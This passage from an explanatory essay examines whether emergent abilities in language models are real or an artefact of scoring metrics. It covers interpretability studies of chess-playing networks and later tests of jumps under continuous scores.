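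In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that finding a smooth metric for some tasks does not show that one exists for all tasks. He pointed to the tasks in the 2022 survey whose scores jumped even with partial credit. But some metrics that give partial credit can also produce jumps, which weakens this evidence. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so the whole score is zero if any share is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a three-word answer identical to the correct one can score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and a similar metric called ROUGE-L-Sum both change abruptly when the error rate changes slightly. Berti and colleagues cite French-to-English translation as an example of a jump under a continuous metric, but that jump was measured with BLEU.

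The derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly, so the same objection does not apply to the bends that the survey found in the loss itself, such as the one for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet.

Wei also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before rising steeply. The formula p^k can't produce this pattern from steady improvement, because exact match rises whenever p does. Either p must fall and then rise, or the distribution of errors must change, so the scoring rule is not the whole explanation.

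Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain even with continuous metrics or predictions of a single step. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) later reported sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, which should change smoothly according to the derivation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concluded that metrics explain some reported cases of emergence but not all.

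### Metrics chosen after the fact

In online discussions of the paper, critics complained that it had explained away known jumps by picking new metrics after the results were in. With hindsight, someone can nearly always find a scale on which a curve looks straight. Accuracy was the obvious metric to choose beforehand, so a jump in it was a real surprise.

The complaint is fair about the timing, but the metrics were not arbitrary. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already among BIG-Bench's metrics, and edit distance is a standard way to compare strings. The formula k(1 − p) also gave Schaeffer and colleagues a reason to expect edit distance to change smoothly. Miranda points out that partial credit is familiar from school exams too, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some marks and isn't judged incapable of mathematics.

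If choosing a new metric can make any jump look smooth, it can also make any smooth curve jump, as the image experiments showed. Anyone claiming emergence therefore needs a reason to prefer the metric that shows the jump. Wei argues that for many tasks, people want a correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to care about exact match, but a sudden rise in exact match could still come from gradual underlying progress.

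Choosing a metric in advance and applying it to untested models and tasks could settle the complaint about hindsight. A defender of the paper predicted in the same discussions that edit distance and the Brier score would keep showing gradual progress on most benchmarks. Because that prediction could fail, it is a better test than rescoring old results.

### When a task will be solved

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With practice, the height of the athlete's jump increases gradually, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures the height can see success approaching. Barak accepts that many sudden improvements in language models follow this pattern but denies that this makes all emergent abilities a mirage. To solve a reasoning task, a model must get a series of steps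 right, and researchers often don't know how to divide the task into those steps until a model has solved it. Until then, they can measure only whether the model succeeds, like a coach who can see whether the athlete clears the hurdle but can't measure the height of the jump.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were "still unpredictable" in the sense that the paper does not explain which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when. The derivation partly fills this gap for exact match on arithmetic. In the invented family above, a forecaster could measure losses of 1.2 at a billion parameters and 0.38 at 10 billion, extend the power law to 0.12 at 100 billion, and predict a steep rise to about 55% of five-digit answers correct.

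The forecast becomes much less certain for tasks with many steps. Suppose an answer requires 50 correct tokens, and we want to predict how large a model must be to get half its answers perfect. Starting from the same model with a billion parameters, an α of −0.5 gives about 7.5 trillion parameters, while −0.4 gives about 70 trillion. A modest error in the slope of a smooth curve changes the predicted size almost tenfold. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth metric to predict exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, though he agreed that a metric that could do so would be very significant. Schaeffer and colleagues had not attempted this kind of forecast.

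## The case that emergence lies in what a network has learned, not in a steep curve

The Wei and Schaeffer teams disagree about curves, but both judge emergence by a model's task scores. Some complexity scientists think that neither a steep curve nor a smooth one can settle the question. In their field, a system shows emergence when its parts organise in a way that allows a much shorter description of what the whole does. Such a reorganisation and a jump in a network's score can each happen without the other, so researchers have to look inside the network to find the reorganisation. Chess suits this work because researchers always know the exact position the network should be tracking, as *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) points out.

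### Shorter descriptions

Krakauer and colleagues explain their definition with fluids. Describing water molecule by molecule requires tracking the position and momentum of every one. Fluid dynamics instead predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Physicists call this coarse-graining, and the bulk quantities are said to screen off the molecules because anyone who has them can ignore the molecular details. On this view, a claim of emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description that still predicts what the system will do, but it doesn't require an abrupt change. McKenzie, who defines emergence by novelty instead, says nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it.

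Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change produces such an organisation |
| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more cheaply |
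| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | What the system gained from one task helps it with different tasks |

Sudden change is on the list, but it counts only if a new organisation comes with it. A program that works only once its last component is in place will improve abruptly, but Krakauer and colleagues deny that the abruptness makes the improvement emergent. They also doubt the comparison with boiling water, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both.

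Training also makes it harder to argue that a language model's abilities are emergent. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. But training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit text that is already full of facts and rules. Krakauer and colleagues call the crystal a "knowledge-out" system and the language model a "knowledge-in" system. The more information about the world the text contains, the less surprising the model's abilities are. In the extreme case, the model would have an internal part for every regularity in the text, with no coarse-graining.

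They leave room for emergence in trained systems, since they accept flocks of birds and receptive fields in the brain as examples of emergence. But they also write that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. These positions are compatible if the emergent property is a by-product of training rather than its target. When a network learns to predict the moves of chess players, good moves are the target and an internal map of the board is a by-product, so the map is the better candidate for emergence.

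### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues examine three claims about language models: that abilities improve sharply with scale, that models can do things they were not specifically trained to do, and that predicting text gives them internal models of the world. They find the evidence for all three provocative but incomplete. For the first two, nobody has conclusively verified that the abilities are new, general, absent from simpler models, and independent of memorised data or shortcuts. They are more persuaded by unpublished work on a convolutional network, a type mostly used for images. In that work, the statistical structure of what the network had learned changed form at the model size where its error peaked before falling again.

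Even a proven emergent capability would not amount to what they call emergent intelligence, which means solving many problems with few ideas and little effort, or "less is more". A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't adapt one of them to a new purpose or notice that two problems are alike. Physicists, by contrast, reuse the inverse-square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. They also cite an experiment in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could form the same pattern of brain activity through trial and error, but people could form it within minutes after hearing an explanation. In 2025 they thought no language model had been shown to do anything of this kind.

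That last judgement is open to dispute, because a language model also changes its behaviour as soon as it reads a new instruction, without any training. Its internal representations may or may not reorganise in the same economical way, which an experiment could test. The distinction also has little bearing on what models will be able to do. Krakauer and colleagues expect many of language models' capabilities to exceed people's, as calculators' have for decades, so a model could outperform people at many tasks and still fail their test of intelligence.

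### Examples in the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, also think the curves mislead, but for a different reason. They attribute most reported emergent abilities to in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, larger models get predictably better at using the examples in a prompt. Instruction tuning, extra training on following instructions, also helps larger models. A model that appears to have learned to solve a new kind of problem may therefore only have become better at working out from the prompt what the tester wants.

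A tester can tell these explanations apart by removing the examples and using models without instruction tuning. If an ability then disappears, Lu and colleagues do not count it as a separate emergent ability.

One reply is that the same question then applies to in-context learning, which is itself emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense if small models can't learn from examples in a prompt and large ones can. Explaining dozens of abilities by one would still be progress, especially if that one improves predictably.

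Another reply is that a model can have an ability that a bare prompt fails to bring out. ChatGPT, for example, played legal chess for much longer when it received the full game record each turn. The record made clear what kind of text should come next, but did not teach it chess. Making this clear is also part of what examples and instruction tuning do. Networks trained only on chess avoid this problem, because testers give them neither instructions nor solved examples.

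### Reading the board from a network

The best-known attempt to find an internal world model used Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Researchers trained a language model called OthelloGPT on sequences of legal moves, without showing it a board. They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it runs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a later team trained 64 linear probes, one per square, which identified the contents of every square almost perfectly.

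Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence through compression, but they note that another analysis found the supposed map was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and that the evidence that the network used the map to choose moves was weak.

OthelloGPT was trained on random games, and the same methods had worked poorly on a version trained on games between people. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tried them on chess. He trained an 8-layer network with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer network with 50 million to predict the next character in records of 16 million Lichess games. More than 99% of their moves were legal. Memorised games can't explain this, since by the tenth turn none of the 100 games in a sample matched any game in the training data.

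Each layer of these networks produces a list of 512 numbers, A. The probe for one square multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get 13 totals, one for each kind of piece of either colour and one for an empty square. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities:

P = softmax(A · W)

Karvonen fitted the probe's weights on 10,000 games and tested them on 10,000 others. The probe can only add up weighted numbers, which is not enough to work out a position from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the network must already have worked out most of the position. The best probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, which is the fair baseline because at least half the squares are always empty.

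If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.6% per square would mean getting all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time (0.996^64).

The networks had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which the game records did not state. A probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the larger network, against 69.3% in an untrained one. Estimating skill helps a network predict the players' next moves, including the bad ones.

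### Deleting a pawn

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Researchers check for this by changing the activations directly and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the numbers his probe associated with a pawn on that square. He left the text of the game unchanged. If the network relies on this representation, it should now play as if the pawn were gone.

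He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each. Without the intervention, 40.5% of the larger network's moves would have been legal on a board without the piece, because the network usually moved that piece. With the intervention, 92% were legal. But the edit also blurred the network's representation of other pawns.

He changed the network's playing strength in a similar way. He averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to its activations while it played the weakest level of Stockfish. From the normal starting position, its score rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. In games that began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, so the network probably played badly because it predicted bad moves.

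### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

A network with a correct model of chess should never make an illegal move, however strange the game. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call such a network sound. They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters on human, computer and random games, and none was sound.

Balogh and Jelasity tested their networks against an opponent that plays only legal moves but picks the ones most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 97% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67%. Another opponent chose the moves that made a board probe's reading as wrong as possible, which should work well if the network relies on the board that the probe reads. It succeeded in only 54% of games, less often than random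 play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board found by the probe has no causal role in the choice of move.

This seems to contradict Karvonen's result, but the difference may come from which layers the studies examined. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his 8-layer network, 85.5% of moves were legal after an edit at layer 5, but only 42.5% after an edit at layer 8, close to the 41% with no edit. A network may use its map mainly in the middle layers, so a probe on the last layer could miss the map's effect. The illegal moves are harder to reconcile with Karvonen's result. They are evidence that any such map is reliable mainly in games like those in the training data.

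### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero receives the board directly, so finding the position inside it would reveal little about what it has learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, instead looked inside the network for ideas that people use to judge positions, such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). AlphaZero learned without human games, so it could not have copied these ideas from people.

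The researchers took concept definitions from the code of an older Stockfish version and added 116 of their own. They fitted probes at every layer of the network and at many points in a training run of a million steps. For numerical concepts, they measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² was very low early on, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and passed 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000. Many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps.

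McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, became important at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games by successive versions before he saw these measurements and described much the same order. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 through a better grasp of material, and that later versions improved most in king safety.

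A second training run gave similar results for the concepts, but AlphaZero's choice of openings depended more on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one standard reply for Black, and the other two preferred another.

These probes establish only a correlation. McGrath and colleagues warn that AlphaZero may represent something that usually accompanies a human concept rather than the concept itself. Changing one concept at a time would be a stronger test, but that is hard to do in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king.

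In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. They extracted new concepts from its activations, without human labels, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated those concepts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes these as machine-specific concepts that can be passed on to people. Four players are too few to measure how much such lessons help. But an idea that a person can learn from examples and apply elsewhere is fairly compact, which is what Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

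### Looking ahead without search

Strong players and ordinary chess programs consider future moves before they choose. A network without search might do something similar internally, or it might recognise good moves by their appearance. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using a 109-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero without its search. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

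In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one, a technique called activation patching.

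Copying the square where the player's second move lands, h4 in this example, reduced the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square averaged a reduction of only 0.55. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

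The puzzles were not typical chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the researchers filtered the puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also examined only one line of play per puzzle, and they do not claim to know the full algorithm.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed up both points with the same network. He found traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both sides' moves, although the seventh was faint. The component that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information back from these later moves, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism to look different distances ahead. In positions with two good options, disrupting the follow-up to one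 often made the network favour the other, as expected if the network weighs both. The effects varied widely with the pattern of moves, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated those tests on 8,648 puzzles that the network got wrong even though an earlier layer had ranked the right move first. They found each layer's ranking by feeding its activations straight into the part of the network that selects a move.

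The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these failed puzzles. A probe read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved ones. But the last layers replaced the solution, often with a quieter and safer move. About 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

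Sandmann and colleagues tested the failed puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training data, and it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. The network's caution therefore did not simply come from its training data. The network had probably learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it to puzzles that required riskier moves.

A network can compute a solution and still score zero on a benchmark. A modest change in its last layers could then raise the score sharply without adding any new ability to find solutions, which makes benchmark scores harder for both sides to interpret. Evidence from internal structure is also harder to interpret, because a network may not act on what a mechanism inside it computes.

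### Applying the criteria to chess

The chess networks meet some of the five conditions better than others. Karvonen's board map is a compressed representation, and his edits are good evidence that the network uses it. Evidence for novel bases comes from Monroe and colleagues, who broke down the activations of a chess transformer into simpler features. Many of these features corresponded to standard tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and were most active on the squares involved. The features resemble an alphabet of chess ideas, but no one has yet shown how much of the network's play a small number of them would explain.

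The case is weakest on generalisation. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, but *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that it struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. The pieces move as usual and the aim is the same, so a player who relied on general principles should lose little except opening knowledge.

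Most of these studies examined networks of a single size, so they provide little evidence about scaling or criticality. Karvonen compared networks of two sizes, and both had an accurate map of the board. Training a series of much smaller networks on the same games could show whether the map forms gradually or at a particular size, and whether legal play improves along with it.

Screening off suggests another test. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position with the same legal replies. If the board map plays the same role as pressure in fluid dynamics, the network's predictions of legal moves should be the same for all these games. Balogh and Jelasity cite earlier work in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues compared whole sequences in a related way and found that generative models had not recovered the true rules.

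## Whether jumps across model sizes survive continuous metrics

Researchers can test the metric explanation without looking inside a network. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a jump should disappear when researchers score the same outputs on a scale without thresholds. Several teams have since tried this, mostly with models whose probabilities they could read directly, and only some of the jumps disappeared. Two of the teams also found causes of a sudden rise that have little to do with scoring.

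### What each side predicts

Suppose a family of models takes a test with four options per question, and accuracy stays at 25% until some model size and then climbs. If the metric explains the jump, the average probability that the models give the right option should already be rising with size among the models stuck at 25% accuracy. If emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it is more than a scoring effect, that probability should also stay at 25% and start to rise at about the same model size as accuracy does.

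The average probability of the right option suits this test better than the Brier score, which also improves when a model becomes less overconfident. That average can rise above 0.25 only if the model's answers have some connection to the questions. With four options and the squared gaps added up, a model that gives each option 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues treat every score above 0.75 as no better than guessing, which is wrong in some cases. A model that is right 40% of the time and always fully confident scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, although guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

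### Ability plotted against loss

Du and colleagues thought model size was the wrong horizontal axis because Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam after less training compute. They instead plotted ability against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text.

Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested snapshots on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on a single curve for each task. They then trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens each. The smaller models largely followed the same curves. A small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

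Scores on eight of the tasks improved steadily from the beginning. The other four tasks were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

The researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The probability stayed at the guessing level until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only at values worse than 0.75. The probability result is good evidence against the metric explanation for these two exams, because that metric has no built-in cutoff and doesn't improve just because a model becomes less overconfident.

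The multiple-choice format is not a sufficient explanation either. A reading test called RACE has much the same format as MMLU, with worked examples in the prompt, but scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

All the points beyond the threshold on MMLU come from snapshots of three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models reached it. The value of 2.2 also holds only for this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Loss does not always reliably predict a model's abilities, either. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their emergent abilities after a change in the kind of text involved.

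### A bend or a jump

Du and colleagues summarise their result with a formula in which L is the loss, η is the threshold, and a score of 0 means chance:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training data, they combine this with a scaling law that has a floor L∞, below which no model of any size can go:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

The score then leaves chance at the size N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

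The formula allows both a jump and a bend. If f is already 20 points just below the threshold, the score jumps from 0 to 20. If f starts at zero, the curve only changes direction. Suppose that the floor is 1.7, N₀ is a billion parameters, α is 0.3, and the score rises by 10 points for every 0.1 that the loss falls below 2.2 (apart from the threshold, these values are invented):

| Parameters | Loss | Score above chance |
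|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.70 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 2.20 | 0 |
| 20 billion | 2.11 | 9 |
| 50 billion | 2.01 | 19 |
| 100 billion | 1.95 | 25 |
| 1 trillion | 1.83 | 37 |

Someone who tested only the models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would see scores of 0, 0 and 25, and might well report a jump. Scores climb steadily across the models in between, and a model with 11 billion parameters would score about 1.

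Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold, which describes a bend in the curve. Later surveys have made the change sound more abrupt. Berti and colleagues say that the jumps persisted under continuous metrics, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Du and colleagues' study as evidence of sharp transitions.

A bend in the curve is still a problem for the metric explanation, which implies visible progress on both sides of the threshold. A bend also meets Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, but it does not show that the change is sharp. Jones found curves of the same shape for Hex.

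### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average can also stay flat while the individual scores move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks that show emergence. They scored each answer as −(1 − q)², where q is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gave to the available options. They then sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had done on them.

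On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better, giving a U-shaped curve. On the easiest, it improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. Steady improvement on the easiest questions began at roughly the compute at which overall accuracy began to rise sharply. For MMLU, that was about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which lies between the compute of GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model, the last to score near chance, and its 175-billion-parameter model, the first to score well above it.

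An invented family of five models shows how this can produce a flat average. The test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions with four options each, and the table gives the average probability of the right option:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
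| 5 (largest) | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The last column looks like a textbook case of emergence, although the score is continuous and both groups of questions change at every step. Replacing accuracy with a continuous metric does not reveal these changes, because the two groups' trends cancel in the average.

One MMLU question shows how a larger model can do worse. It asks for the ending of "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but models below the threshold gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the sentence said "does" instead of "doesn't". Making this mistake takes some knowledge of physics, so it may become more common as models improve, until they are good enough to handle the negation.

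Wu and Lo suggest double descent as a possible explanation for the results on the easy questions, but they did not test this. Double descent is a known pattern in which a network's error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows.

Part of the pattern may come from how the questions are sorted. A model that knows nothing about a balanced four-option test must average 25%, so if its guesses happen to lean towards the right answer on some questions, they must lean away from it on others. When researchers sort questions by these same models' results, the questions with lucky guesses go into the easy group and those with unlucky guesses into the hard group. If larger models guess more confidently, the two groups' scores will move apart without any model having learned anything, and the trends will cancel because the models still know nothing. This would not explain why performance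 on the easy questions falls again before the final rise, so Wu and Lo's account may well be partly right.

Under Wu and Lo's continuous score, the jump on Persian-QA, a set of questions in Persian, became a smooth curve, but scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench's arithmetic task still rose sharply. Wu and Lo placed the thresholds by eye, and they doubt that every emergent task has the two opposing trends.

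### Training the same network many times

Most plots of emergence show one trained model per size. If the outcome of training depends partly on chance, such a plot can show a jump even when the odds of success change gradually with size.

Suppose that a training run either acquires a skill and scores 90%, or fails and scores 0%. The share of successful runs rises over five model sizes:

| Size | Successful runs | Mean score | Median score |
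|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.10 | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 40.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 49.5% | 90% |
| 5 (largest) | 0.80 | 72% | 90% |

The mean rises at every step, but it rises least from size 3 to size 4, where the median run goes from complete failure to success. If many laboratories each trained one model per size, about 46% would see a single jump from failure to success, but not all at the same size. About half would see a model succeed and a larger one fail.

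In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results clustered into two groups, one near failure and one near success. The most common result rose abruptly at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the researchers could pick one seed whose results jumped as size increased and another whose results rose almost in a straight line. A larger network needs a different set of starting weights even when the seed number is the same, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

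Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which changes continuously, and the runs still separated into two groups. The groups therefore reflect a real difference in whether individual networks had learned to add longer numbers, and were not created by exact-match scoring.

The ability to handle numbers longer than those in training did appear suddenly as layers were added. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded, and single-layer networks failed however wide they were, despite perfect scores on the lengths they had trained on. At three layers, the successful runs already formed a group separate from the failed runs, though most runs still failed. Learning the skill therefore required a minimum size, but anyone who trained only one network per size would probably have overestimated that minimum.

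Training large language models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When practice questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above, and at more than 20%, they all scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed fewer practice questions, with all its copies scoring around chance or better at 10%.

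The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, but not in the loss on the training text. But a score near 0% on a four-option test is far worse than guessing, which means the model was not giving valid answers. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether a damaged model had relearned the test's format. This result is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than the addition experiment is about addition.

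The mean can also jump. In another experiment, small networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. When other sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10% of the training text, mean accuracy on new kinds of sentences rose from near 0% to about 80%. Adding layers also made the scores more extreme. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, while most of those with six layers scored 100% and a few scored 0%.

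Chance matters in ordinary language models too, at least in small ones. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested Pythia, an open family of models with ten training runs at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The sizes at which chance determined success were far smaller than GPT-3. Chance may also affect harder skills at much larger sizes, but nobody can afford enough training runs at those sizes to find out.

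### Facts and leaderboards

Two further studies from 2025, both described by Berti and colleagues, seem to contradict each other. In one, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models memorised them. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, or above a critical model size, memorisation rose sharply. The transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so a threshold in the metric cannot have caused them. Gu and colleagues explain that a model has limited capacity and does best by using it for whatever reduces the overall loss most, which leaves out rare facts until the model is large enough or the facts are common enough.

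Sun and Wang analysed public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six mostly harder ones. Scores on all 12 benchmarks changed gradually with model size, with some dips but no sharp transitions. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one.

The two results are compatible. Gu and colleagues controlled the training text, whereas the leaderboard models came from many developers with different data and methods. If each family jumps at its own size, a curve fitted to thousands of models from many families will still be smooth, just as the mean over random seeds is smooth. The leaderboard study is therefore strong evidence against a universal size at which language models acquire these abilities, but weak evidence about jumps within a family.

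### Which jumps remain

The main results under continuous scores are these:

| Ability | Continuous score | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Token edit distance | Schaeffer and colleagues | Smooth, with four sizes |
| Three BIG-Bench tasks in LaMDA | Brier score | Schaeffer and colleagues | Smooth |
| Persian-QA | Squared gap for the right option | Wu and Lo | Smooth |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic | Squared gap for the right option | Wu and Lo | Still rises sharply |
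| MMLU | Probability of the right option | Du and colleagues | Flat, then a gradual climb |
| MMLU | Squared gap for the right option | Wu and Lo | Still rises sharply |
| C-Eval | Probability of the right option | Du and colleagues | Flat, then a gradual climb |
| Recall of invented biographies | Loss | Gu and colleagues | Sharp transition |

Both sides of the dispute tested arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for each correct digit and had only four models, while Wu and Lo had 56 and measured how much more likely each was to give the right answer than the wrong ones. A model can get better at individual digits long before the right answer becomes its most likely one, so both results may be correct.

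The broadest test, by Xia and colleagues (2023), found almost no jumps, but its measure was poorly suited to the question. The study tracked how well Meta's OPT models predicted the correct options on 74 BIG-Bench tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites it as evidence that emergence "largely evaporates" under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues object that the models also got better at predicting the wrong options, as LaMDA had, and that their predictions of correct and wrong options diverged only near the end of training.

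Wei and colleagues reported jumps on some tasks even with metrics that give partial credit, and whether those jumps are real remains unsettled. Berti and colleagues list modified arithmetic, chemical elements, translation from French and phonetic transliteration among the tasks where jumps persist under continuous metrics, but metrics such as BLEU can also create jumps.

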